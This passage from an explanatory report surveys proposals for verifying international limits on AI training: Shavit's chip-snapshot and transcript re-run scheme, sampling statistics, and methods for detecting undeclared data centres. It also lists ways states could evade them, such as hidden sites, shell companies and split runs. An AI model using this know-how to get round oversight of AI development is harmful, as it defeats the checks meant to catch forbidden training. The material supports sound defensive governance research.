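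They also asked at least one AI company to measure the compute used in a single project in great detail. Developers had no common standard for this. Two honest companies could count operations differently, because chips do arithmetic at different levels of precision and many projects build on already trained models. Good accounting would let an auditor notice that a company had more compute than its declared project used, and ask about the rest. A verifier would use the same subtraction, K − V, for the reference rule. Brundage and colleagues did not ask for comprehensive reporting from everyone, and they were unsure who should see the figures. Their remaining hardware request was that governments pay for more academic computing, so that researchers without a financial interest could test industry's claims.

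The group discusses international agreements mainly in an appendix, much of which is about autonomous weapons. It describes hardware there as "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because a chip performs a known number of operations per second and inspectors can count and track chips. It admits that it is unclear what hardware verification would look like in arms control, or whether it would be feasible, and leaves it to "stakeholders" to consider how the properties of hardware could help.

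By April 2020 a large and well-connected group had identified what most later verification designs would check, but it had not designed a way to check it. It addressed its requests to broad categories such as "industry and academia", "one or more AI labs" and "government funding bodies", and nobody in them was obliged to respond.

### Mittelsteadt's drones

The following year the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a paper that dealt directly with treaties, *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance* (Mittelsteadt, 2021). Mittelsteadt observed that people had proposed many rules for military AI but "few practical verification mechanisms", and he expected arms control to make little progress without them. His main example was a rule that a drone may not use force without a human decision.

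Confirming this is difficult because a hidden AI program could sit anywhere in the drone's software, and no military is likely to let an inspector see all of it. Mittelsteadt proposes dividing the drone into subsystems. The part that releases weapons becomes a *verification zone*, which inspectors may examine. Other parts can stay closed as *quarantine zones*, where inspectors assume that AI is present. Commands can enter the verification zone only through a checkpoint, a short piece of code that rejects orders from unauthorised sources. If the checkpoint accepts firing orders only from a human operator, the inspector doesn't need to know how the navigation system works. CargoScan worked on the same principle.

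The drone's owner could change the code as soon as the inspector left. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests that inspectors keep a *hash* of the code, a short string of characters calculated from it. Even a small edit produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the secret code. He also considers scrambling the code so that it runs but cannot be read, although DARPA estimated that an attacker could undo the best existing scrambling in about a day. Another option might be a sensor that picks up the faint radiation from working electronics. DARPA-funded researchers had used such signals to detect malware more than 99 per cent of the time, but nobody had adapted the technique to arms control.

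Some of this carries over to the reference rule, because hashing would work equally well on a file of model weights. The hardware inspections mostly do not carry over. Mittelsteadt's inspectors look for AI chips in a machine that is not supposed to depend on them, and he cares most about the chips that run finished models. In a data centre, which openly contains thousands of AI chips, the verifier instead wants to know what the chips have computed. The training that the reference rule limits would also be over long before anyone installed the model in a drone.

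Mittelsteadt calls his paper "a list of possibilities, not answers" and wants policymakers to pass each mechanism to engineers. He also recommends that the United States look for foreign research partners, since other countries would have to trust the results. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither assigns the work to any particular engineers.

### Working backwards from the treaty

Mittelsteadt started from rules that people wanted for military AI and noticed that hardly anyone had proposed practical ways to check them. Wasil and colleagues started from possible international agreements and asked which violations a verifier would have to detect. A fuller version of the exercise lists everything an agreement would need and then looks for whoever is supplying each item. An agency like the one OpenAI proposed, enforcing the reference rule in mid-2023, would have needed at least four things:

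1. *A record of where the chips are.* Since October 2022 American exporters had needed licences to sell many advanced chips and related components to certain destinations. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these licences did not help anyone monitor chips accumulating inside the United States, and that some Chinese companies avoided the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers.
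2. *A way to tell what the chips did.* Shavit had published a design.
3. *A way to protect secrets during checks.* Brundage and colleagues had asked industry and academia for more secure AI chips.
4. *Inspectors with the right to enter.* OpenAI suggested that companies begin with voluntary measures.

Every item on the list had at least a proposal or a partial measure behind it, but no organisation was due to deliver any of them for a future treaty.

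People who start from the danger of AI can easily miss the need for verification, because their argument seems complete once they have called for an agreement or an agency. In 2023 Baker took the argument further, warning that states might agree on rules for AI and still find the agreement infeasible because they could not verify compliance.

When announcing the 2024 paper, Akash Wasil predicted that if governments became more worried about AI, they might seriously consider ambitious international proposals for only a short time. Officials would immediately ask whether anyone could robustly verify compliance, how an adversary might hide a project, and what each method assumed, so someone would need to have the answers ready beforehand.

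This argument depends on political interest growing faster than engineers can develop verification tools. If interest grew slowly, governments could develop the tools while they negotiated. The test-ban record suggests that even slow negotiations may not leave enough time, since seismologists had adequate tools only after the 1963 treaty.

Wasil also gave a rough count of the field in 2024. Several of the paper's authors were planning further work on verification, and at least two other groups were preparing reports, one of them at RAND according to the paper. That is a small field for something every serious treaty would depend on. Three of the paper's four authors were connected to a fellowship programme at Cambridge, and the fourth worked independently. Wasil and colleagues drew on published literature and informal interviews, and did not claim to be systematic. They called for research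 into tamper-proof hardware and for exercises in which one team tries to cheat a verification system. They did not say who should do either, but Wasil invited interested readers to get in touch.

### How much of the claim is true

The 2020 report, Mittelsteadt's paper and the 2022 proposal for compute monitoring all came before the 2023 calls for AI treaties, so the strong claim that nobody had thought about verification is false. Design work was also under way by then, since Shavit had a detailed scheme for training runs. The claim that nobody was designing anything would have been closer to the truth in 2021, when the main published design covered drones and Brundage and colleagues had said only that chips looked promising.

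The people who made the calls also had links to this work. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2020 report, worked at OpenAI. Mittelsteadt thanks him for his help, and so do the three executives in their post on superintelligence, where they also thank Jade Leung and Helen Toner, two of his co-authors from 2020. At least four other co-authors signed the pause letter: Yoshua Bengio, Shahar Avin, Gillian Hadfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for how little the calls contain about checking. More likely, the open letters and short posts were meant to win agreement on a principle, and pages of engineering would have got in the way. OpenAI described its post as "initial thinking", so it would be unfair to judge it as a treaty plan.

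The weaker version, that nobody had the job of building the means of verification, holds up much better. None of the proposals from 2020 to 2023 makes a particular body responsible for the whole outcome, with a suitable budget and a deadline, or names anyone who would answer for failure. The US Commerce Department, which had legal authority over chip exports, probably came closest to being an owner. But its job was to keep chips away from certain buyers, which does not show a rival that the United States is keeping an agreement. DARPA was paying for useful components, such as the malware detection that Mittelsteadt cites, but for other purposes.

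An intelligence agency may well have been secretly studying how to detect foreign training runs, and public documents cannot rule this out. Like Vela, such a programme would have mainly served the government that paid for it. It would have been even less useful than Vela to the other side, which could not have examined the tools.

Another fair objection is that no treaty on advanced AI was under negotiation in 2023, whereas three governments were already negotiating in 1958. An owner usually needs a client, and campaigners could not appoint an owner themselves. This helps explain why verification had no owner, but it still had none in June 2025, more than two years after the pause letter. That month, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposed a global "Compute Pause Button", a system that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting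 access to computing power. Six of the paper's eight authors gave their affiliation as "Independent", and one of the other two came from the campaign group PauseAI.

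## The first detailed design: checking large training runs by re-running samples

In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute cited a design that was only a few weeks old. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) works out how one government could check another's large training runs and how many inspections this would take. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind, trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.) Shavit splits verification into narrower technical problems and argues that solving them would be enough. He does not claim that the system is ready to build.

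He assumes the prover will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore only has to make cheating likely to be exposed, not impossible. The same system could also check rules about training data or a model's test scores.

### From the chip to the re-run

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights across many chips. In Shavit's design, firmware interrupts each chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory and calculates a hash of them. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts, while the copied weights stay in the prover's storage. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just beforehand. Each copy contains millions or billions of numbers that nobody would arrive at by chance, so the hash identifies the weights the chip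 held without revealing them.

Meanwhile the developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings of the run, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called *checkpoints*. At first the verifier receives only hashes of these records. The hashes keep the data, settings and weights secret, but they commit the developer to one account of the run, which it can't change later without being detected.

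The verifier then picks chips at random from a list of all those the prover owns. An inspector can visit them, or the prover can ship them to a neutral site if it doesn't want foreigners in its data centre. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for tampering. Shavit adds this inspection to remote attestation because a state with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but he expects most such attacks to leave physical damage. The inspection shows that the prover still has the chip and that the chip's log is probably genuine. For every hash in the log, the prover must supply a transcript that leads to the hashed weights.

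The transcript could be false, so somebody has to test it. Repeating every run in full would take as much compute as the original training. Shavit instead proposes repeating a few segments on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The prover loads the real data and weights, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes. It then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares its result W′ with the next recorded checkpoint W. The segment passes if

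‖W′ − W‖ < ε,

where the bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers and ε is a small tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because even honest repeats differ slightly. The cluster reports only whether the transcript passed and whether the run obeyed the rule. Like CargoScan, it answers the treaty's question without showing the verifier the thing it measured.

None of this helps if the prover has chips that are missing from the list. Shavit therefore wants an international group of governments to track chips from the factory to each owner and keep a register. In 2023, he counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make the necessary class of chips. The register would show how many chips exist and who should have them, but rivals could also use it to see how much computing power each owner has.

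### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a fraction f of the prover's chips took part in a forbidden run, and the inspector draws n chips at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − f, so all n draws miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of drawing at least one misused chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

Solving for n gives n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − f). If f is 0.1 per cent and the verifier wants 90 per cent confidence, n = log 0.1 / log 0.999, or about 2,300 draws. At that confidence, n is close to 2.3/f when f is small, so a violation one tenth the size needs ten times as many draws. Raising the confidence from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the number.

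| Share of chips misused | Draws for 90% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 46,050 |

The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so about 2,300 draws are enough whether the prover owns 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as it misuses 0.1 per cent of them. But a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so the verifier has to inspect more chips to detect it.

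The inspector has much less to check with sampling than with the K − V bookkeeping, which required the verifier to account for about 97 per cent of the operations on 100,000 chips. In that example, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 3.2 per cent of the chips for the full 90 days, and 71 random draws would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. The prover still has to log every chip and keep all its transcripts, but inspectors would examine very few.

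Shavit's own formula adds two complications. A chip may have taken part without saving a snapshot, and a run may last through several rounds of inspection. The verifier must inspect at least s chips per round, where

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−rM)))] × M/T.

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, C is the number of chips the prover owns, T is the length of the run in days, M is the number of days between inspections, and r is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The run needs H/(aT) chips, and dividing that number by C gives the fraction f from the simpler formula. The chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−rM). With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, this chance is about 95 per cent.

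Shavit calculates how many chips a verifier would have to inspect to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP within 30 days. Such a run would need about 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a month. If the prover owned 100,000 chips, the verifier would have to inspect 771 a year, or roughly 63 a month. If the prover owned ten million, the verifier would have to inspect about 77,000 a year. Shavit also considers a future stock of ten million chips that are each three times as fast, which would require about 232,000 inspections a year and roughly 232 inspectors. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would require 24,300 inspections a year for 100,000 H100s and 2.4 million for ten million, so the method is much better suited to the largest runs.

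A cheat gains little by changing the schedule. Using fewer chips for longer exposes them to more rounds of inspection, and in Shavit's calculations it lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either. A run's snapshots look legal until it passes the legal threshold, so the formula only guarantees detection of runs that reach twice that threshold. The verifier can correct for this by planning its inspections around half the threshold.

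These statistics are the most solid part of the design, but they give only the chance of finding a relevant chip. To expose a cheat, the transcript test must also detect the false transcript. If the inspector has a 90 per cent chance of finding a relevant chip and the test detects only half of all false transcripts, the overall chance of exposing the cheat is about 45 per cent.

### Can a developer fake the transcript?

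Shavit took the idea of re-running segments from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed it for two other uses: proving ownership of a model after a theft, and showing a customer that a contractor had done the training it was paid for. In both cases the trainer saves checkpoints and a record of which data it used at each step, and the verifier repeats a selection of steps. Jia and colleagues argued that producing a false record would take at least as much work as training the model.

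Later researchers disagreed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that they found ways to produce false proofs with little computation, and lists robustness against cheats and scaling to very large runs as open problems. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that nobody can currently formally prove that such schemes are robust. Some of the weaknesses may persist until researchers understand the mathematics of training better.

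A treaty makes the problem harder. Jia and colleagues only had to deter a cheat who wants to use less compute than the original trainer. A state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use twice as much, and it can base a false transcript on the true one. Shavit calls the stronger requirement *proof-of-training-transcript* and leaves a secure method to future work. He does think the verifier has an advantage, because the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

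Four months later Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offered some tests. The first uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. They measure this memorisation as

M = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training example,

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts a text. In their experiments with a small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, as researchers call the numbers that make up the weights), M was on average highest at the checkpoint straight after the model had trained on the example. The pattern was clearer still in a model with a billion parameters. Checkpoints that a developer has simply invented do not show it, so the verifier can look for suspicious segments without repeating any training.

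Their other main defence is to use a hash of the whole dataset to set the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the developer can't choose either. Changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated order, which makes it very hard to find a second, innocuous dataset that leads to the same final weights. Running the new tests on 1 per cent of the data uses about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, although the verifier still has to repeat some segments to confirm a suspicion.

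Choi and colleagues caught all the published attacks they considered practical at scale, but they say their methods are "not provably robust". The tests can miss small additions of data. A few extra examples barely change the total counted under the reference rule, but they matter if a treaty bans particular training material or if someone wants to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The protocol also reveals the data, code and weights to the verifier. Choi and colleagues suggest Shavit's trusted cluster as the remedy, so the tests depend on another part of the design that somebody would have to build.

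### What Shavit said still had to be built

Researchers have made considerable progress since 2023 on re-running training, mostly with small models. The other items on the list are less advanced.

1. **Training that another machine can repeat exactly: built for small models.** Computers round off after each addition, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library that fixes the order, at a cost of about 60 per cent extra time on a one-billion-parameter model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, then used it for an entire pre-training run of a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip or an Apple chip and get the same result to the last bit, so the tolerance ε is no longer necessary. The run occupied 48 H100s for about a month and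 was roughly five times slower than optimised training would have been. That penalty may fall. *CertiSum* (2026) achieves identical training on AMD and Nvidia chips using four-bit numbers, and is often faster than training in a common 16-bit format.

2. **A cheap transcript check that a determined state cannot fool: partly built.** Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, take a fingerprint of the model at every update and repeat 1 per cent of the updates. On models of up to two billion parameters, this made training at most 1.19 times as long and caught data tampering at the levels that researchers consider harmful. But their fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machines, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter its behaviour. That may be reasonable for a university group. It is a bold assumption about a state, given how quickly DARPA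 expected attackers to undo scrambled code.

3. **A way to do the checks without exposing secrets: not yet built for training at the scale a treaty would cover.** Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing everything. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can produce one about a finished model with 13 billion parameters in 131 seconds. It is fast because it ignores the training and tests only the result, so it cannot tell a verifier how many operations the run took. Liu and Sharma find zero-knowledge proofs of training itself usually too slow to be practical, though they also cite a June 2026 preprint by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title claims that such proofs are possible for frontier AI training.

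4. **Firmware that saves snapshots, and a neutral cluster to check them: still classed as research in 2026.** Scher and Thiergart put logging weights on the chip at one to five years away. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the combination of chip logs, transcript checks and a jointly trusted cluster as needing research and development. The 2026 systems for auditing training don't fill this gap, because they start from a run that the trainer has chosen to disclose. Shavit's snapshots are supposed to reveal the runs it has not disclosed. Many chips already in use in 2023 also lacked the necessary security features, and runs small enough to fit on such chips would escape the system.

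5. **A way to tell training from other work: proposed, without a demonstration at scale.** AI chips also run climate models and other simulations, which have no weights to record. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone solved this, and the exemption is an obvious place to hide a run. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running samples of declared simulations too, in the same way as training.

6. **A register of chips: a job for governments.** Better software for auditing training contributes nothing to it.

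Much of this progress came from people who wanted something other than a treaty. Donaghy and colleagues work at Gensyn, which wants open models whose origins anyone can check. Liu and Sharma are worried about machine-learning papers that nobody can reproduce. *ReplayAudit* (2026) is for customers who pay another company to adapt a model for them. These users need some of what a treaty verifier needs, but they don't need one system that works on the largest runs, keeps everything secret and withstands an attack by a government. Shavit addressed his next steps to chipmakers, AI companies, governments and researchers generally, so no particular group was responsible for combining the parts.

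### Reinforcement learning and inference

Shavit was thinking mainly of *pre-training*, in which a model learns from a huge body of text the developer assembled beforehand. Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training data are therefore largely the model's own attempts, which don't exist when the run begins.

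This undermines one of the main protections against false transcripts, because a developer can't commit at the start to data it does not yet have. Shavit acknowledged the difficulty, and Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. A developer could instead commit to each batch as it appears. *ReplayAudit* has a similar procedure for ordinary fine-tuning, in which the trainer records every step, seals the record and only then learns which steps the auditor will repeat. Sealing stops the developer from changing the record later, but it would not show that the model produced the recorded attempts, so the verifier would have to re-run some of the attempts as well as the weight updates. Exact repetition is harder here because developers often use different software for generating attempts and for training. *CertiSum* lists making the two agree as one of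 its uses.

The reference rule also becomes ambiguous, because generating attempts is inference and may not count towards the threshold. A long run can involve a great deal of inference, so leaving it out would let a developer put a lot of compute into improving a model while declaring a small training run. Counting it would require the verifier to know what the outputs were for.

A verifier can answer only part of that question from snapshots. Shavit considers ordinary inference an easy case, because the verifier can match the weights on the chip to a known model. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts usually receive new weights as training proceeds, so their snapshots would not match any released model and the prover would have to explain them. But a developer can use a finished model to write training examples for its successor. The chips doing this hold the same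 weights as chips that serve customers, and a snapshot can't show where the outputs went. Re-running a sample of the declared inference, as Baker and colleagues propose, would confirm that the outputs are genuine, but it would not reveal who used them.

The chip register, the random snapshots and the sampling formula would still work for reinforcement learning, but the transcript check needs new methods. Before anyone could design those methods, the treaty's drafters would have to decide which inference counts as training.

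## Four reports that mapped the methods, 2024 and 2025

Shavit's method checks what registered chips have done, so it cannot catch a state that keeps some of its chips off the register. Four groups surveyed a wider range of methods, including ways to look for hidden chips. Wasil and colleagues published in August 2024, Scher and Thiergart in November 2024, and both Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues in July 2025. All four groups thought that governments could verify some important rules on AI if they made a serious effort. Their estimates are expert judgements, based mainly on published research and conversations with specialists, and nobody has tested them on a working system.

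### Looking for a data centre that nobody declared

Wasil and colleagues described ten methods that might detect an unauthorised training run, an unauthorised data centre, or both. They sorted the methods by whose cooperation the verifier needs. Five, the national technical means, need no permission from the suspected state. Three are inspections, in which the state lets people into its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The remaining two depend on rules about chip design, because the chips would have to report their location or signal a forbidden use.

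Inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know about, so the search for a hidden data centre has to begin with the five methods that need no permission. Wasil and colleagues also suggest how a state might evade each of them.

| Method | What the verifier looks for | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling units, deliveries of computers, waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
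| Electricity monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | A sudden rise in imports of AI chips | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Staff, contractors or neighbours who know about the site | Keep the staff small and secretive |

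None of these clues proves much alone. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, but an AI data centre looks much like an ordinary one from above. However, if a region imports far more AI chips than its declared sites need, and its electricity use rises with no new factory to explain it, a verifier could ask for an inspection at short notice. Inspectors at chip factories can also help, because floor area and the number of chipmaking machines limit how many chips a state could have produced.

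Besides a site's location, its electricity use might reveal roughly how many operations its chips performed. Wasil and colleagues say that this kind of estimate is unproven in practice and that detailed energy data would be hard to get, but they expect large AI projects to have trouble hiding their power use.

Scher and Thiergart disagree, because a state could split the work among smaller sites. They calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a state could put the cluster in one of them. The state could also generate the power itself. The reactors on American warships produce from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, and the navy has at least 100 of them.

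A site of that size could seriously undermine the reference rule. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 5,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. Twenty such sites together would reach 10^26 in a month if splitting the run carried no penalty. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state would accept even a 30 per cent penalty. They also estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years the same computation would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

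They prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because few factories make the most advanced AI chips and most data centres contain none. Non-AI work used more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity when they wrote, so a search of all large data centres would waste most of its effort and would intrude on places such as governments' classified networks. They make an exception for treaties that cover only very large sites, because a verifier might reliably find a site with more than 50,000 AI chips.

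Chips that have already left the factory are a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and knew of no central record of where they were. If there were three million and the verifier lost track of 1 per cent, the missing 30,000 could perform 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. The verifier could also keep track of people, since only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking. It would be suspicious if many of them stopped publishing and changed jobs at about the same time, but tracking them would seriously invade their privacy.

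Wasil and colleagues leave later researchers to work out how energy use relates to training, how an international inspectorate would make decisions, and how states should respond to violations of different sizes. Their ten methods focus on development, so someone would have to find other ways to detect banned uses of finished models.

### Using access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organised their report around three goals for a verifier: finding out where AI chips are, confirming that known chips are not being used in a large training run, and confirming that a test of a model was genuine. For most mechanisms, they rate feasibility and estimate how long design and installation would take. They rate feasibility "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if the mechanism still needs some innovation that fewer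 than 200 experts could probably supply in a year.

Their central claim is that a state can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors see more.

| What the verifier wants to confirm | With a lot of access | With less access, after more research |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspectors count the chips and monitor everything that enters or leaves (up to two years) | Chips report their own location (two to four years) |
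| That known chips are not doing a large training run | Inspectors read the code (little new research) | Secure devices beside the chips check the work (two to five years) |
| That a test used the right model | Inspectors watch the test (little new research) | Hardware isolates the test and identifies the model (one to four years) |

An inspector with access to the code may learn a state's most valuable AI secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live at the data centre and have little contact with home. They could leave once their knowledge is out of date, which may take months or a couple of years if AI is advancing quickly.

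Two of the proposals need less access than that. In the first, an inspector reads the code once, confirms that the chips are doing permitted work, and records their power use and network traffic while they do it. From then on the verifier only checks that the measurements still match. The initial visit makes cheating harder. Suppose that training keeps chips 40 per cent busy and inference 20 per cent. Without the visit, a state could disguise training as inference by running it at half speed, and it might accept the slowdown. Imitating the exact pattern of one approved job on the same machines would be much harder. But inspectors would have to return whenever the developer introduced a substantially different kind of work.

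The second proposal limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Data would move at full speed inside a "pod" of, say, 128 chips, but the pod's connection to the outside would be just fast enough for text. This would allow inference, because a pod can answer users without exchanging data with other pods. It would hinder ordinary large-scale training, in which groups of chips constantly have to share their changes to the model.

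By a rough calculation, a pod training a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, must send about 200 gigabytes to share one full update. A pod serving users 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. At that speed, a single update would take almost six days, and a training run normally needs many thousands of updates.

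Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could have such limits working within a year, using existing network equipment and cameras. The main danger is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The limits would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and they would not prevent training inside a single pod. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but less than eight months to reach 10^24, so the method suits a high threshold much better than a low one.

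Access works as a substitute only if governments grant it. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. During the test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspectors should make three visits a year or seven. Allowing foreign inspectors to live in data centres and read code would be a much larger concession. Relying on access therefore replaces part of the engineering problem with a diplomatic one, and it does not help with sites the inspectors do not know about.

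Scher and Thiergart want early work on secure devices that sit beside AI chips, on a data centre that both sides trust, and on chips that can run models but are too inefficient to train them. They also want governments to start tracking existing chips and the supply chain, and to improve the security of model weights. Weight security helps verification because, if a developer can show that a model's weights never leave a few known buildings, a verifier knows where to look for every use of the model. The verifier can no longer know this once someone has stolen and copied the weights.

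Their estimates count from when serious work begins, so a mechanism that was two to four years away in November 2024 remains that far away until someone starts building it. The methods may also work only for a limited time, since Scher and Thiergart doubt that any of them would withstand a cheater aided by superintelligent AI.

### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues looked at a wider range of treaties. Their Oxford report has 27 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

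- Developers will be able to spread a training run over many sites with very little loss of efficiency, so small data centres matter too.
- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

A verification scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The fourth assumption is particularly useful because a treaty that exempted military data centres would be easier to negotiate, but a state could move its forbidden training run into one.

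They first find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. States that put money, chips or staff into a joint project would usually learn enough from it to see that nobody is misusing its resources. States could also verify agreements to share knowledge or chips, within limits, because the giver has to accept some risk that the receiver will misuse them. Verifying rules on data centre computations, such as the reference rule, would first take the five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues answer "maybe" on whether the same five years would be enough for a system that detects and responds to emergencies in AI computations.

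The second finding is that some rules will probably remain too hard to verify. Detailed regulation of AI in weapons and other mobile devices is the main example. Mittelsteadt's scheme for inspecting drones covered only one narrow rule and still required access to military hardware. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to still be "limited" after five years.

The third finding is that governments and researchers can improve these prospects now. For rules on data centres, Harack and colleagues propose installing verification equipment at each data centre and building a neutral one that both sides have inspected. Each data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, which work like Shavit's hashes. The neutral centre, like his trusted cluster, would check the real data against these commitments. The commitments could come from security functions that some leading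 AI chips already have, or from new equipment in the data centre's network.

The timetable is less certain than "five years" suggests. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy equipment outside the chip in as little as several months of focused effort, but new functions inside chips would take several years to spread. They also say many questions remain about how difficult and expensive the network version would be at large scale, and how long it would take. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof case to existing chips would take one to three years. The "several months" estimate is best read as the time to a first working version under good conditions.

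The neutral data centre may be the slowest part. Both sides have to believe that its hardware contains no backdoors, but Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Inspectors can take apart a sample, but they still have to trust the rest. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a facility is one to six years away.

Harack and colleagues list seven areas for research. Three are open questions: whether the security functions in existing chips can resist extremely sophisticated attacks, whether rivals could manufacture chips together, and whether checks could cover training data and code as well as models. Three more are designing the new network equipment, developing ways to inspect and monitor data-centre hardware, and drawing up a realistic plan for the neutral site. The last is building data centres in containers,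 which a military could move to a secret location after inspection without removing the monitoring equipment. A state could then prove what its chips are doing without revealing their location to a rival that might attack them.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues thought earlier researchers had listed many mechanisms without working out how to combine them. Four of the five authors worked at RAND or had co-written the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and added their own analysis. RAND published the result as a working paper, before formal peer review.

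They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

1. **Security features in AI chips.** The chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis. This layer gives the most detailed view of what a chip did, so it could catch a false declaration with the smallest margin of error. It fails if a supplier or the prover has tampered with the chip.
2. **Network taps.** These devices copy the data that passes between chips, and a trusted computer compares it with the declared work. A tap could catch a training run that the prover had declared as inference.
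3. **Analogue sensors.** Meters record, for example, how much power the chips use. The verifier re-runs samples of the declared work and checks whether all of it adds up to what the meters show. Unexplained power use could reveal a run that is missing from the records.
4. **Whistleblower programmes.** Staff can report any violation that they know about, including a hidden site. The programme depends on somebody being willing to talk.
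5. **Interviews.** Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. They might catch a violation that nobody volunteers to report but that some people cannot lie about convincingly.
6. **National intelligence.** Agents, intercepted messages and cyber operations can reveal declared or undeclared activity without the prover's consent. Other countries may have difficulty checking the evidence.

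The reason for stacking the layers is that a cheat has to defeat all of them. If layer i catches a violation with probability pᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆).

If six layers each had a 40 per cent chance of success, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the calculation shows why six mediocre methods might be enough.

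It also shows how much the chance of detection depends on the layers being independent, and Baker and colleagues claim only that they are "largely" independent. Taps and sensors would both send their data to a small trusted cluster for analysis, so a flaw in that cluster could disable both layers. A small and loyal workforce could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. If each of these pairs succeeds or fails together, the six layers are equivalent to four, and the chance of detection falls from 95 to 87 per cent.

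A hidden data centre would avoid the taps and meters. In the same example, the three layers based on people would have a 78 per cent chance of finding it, or 64 per cent if whistleblowing and interviews fail together. Baker and colleagues deal with this by giving each layer a separate mechanism for each type of violation. The technical layers would therefore need a way to account for every chip, because a tap can only monitor a site that the verifier has found.

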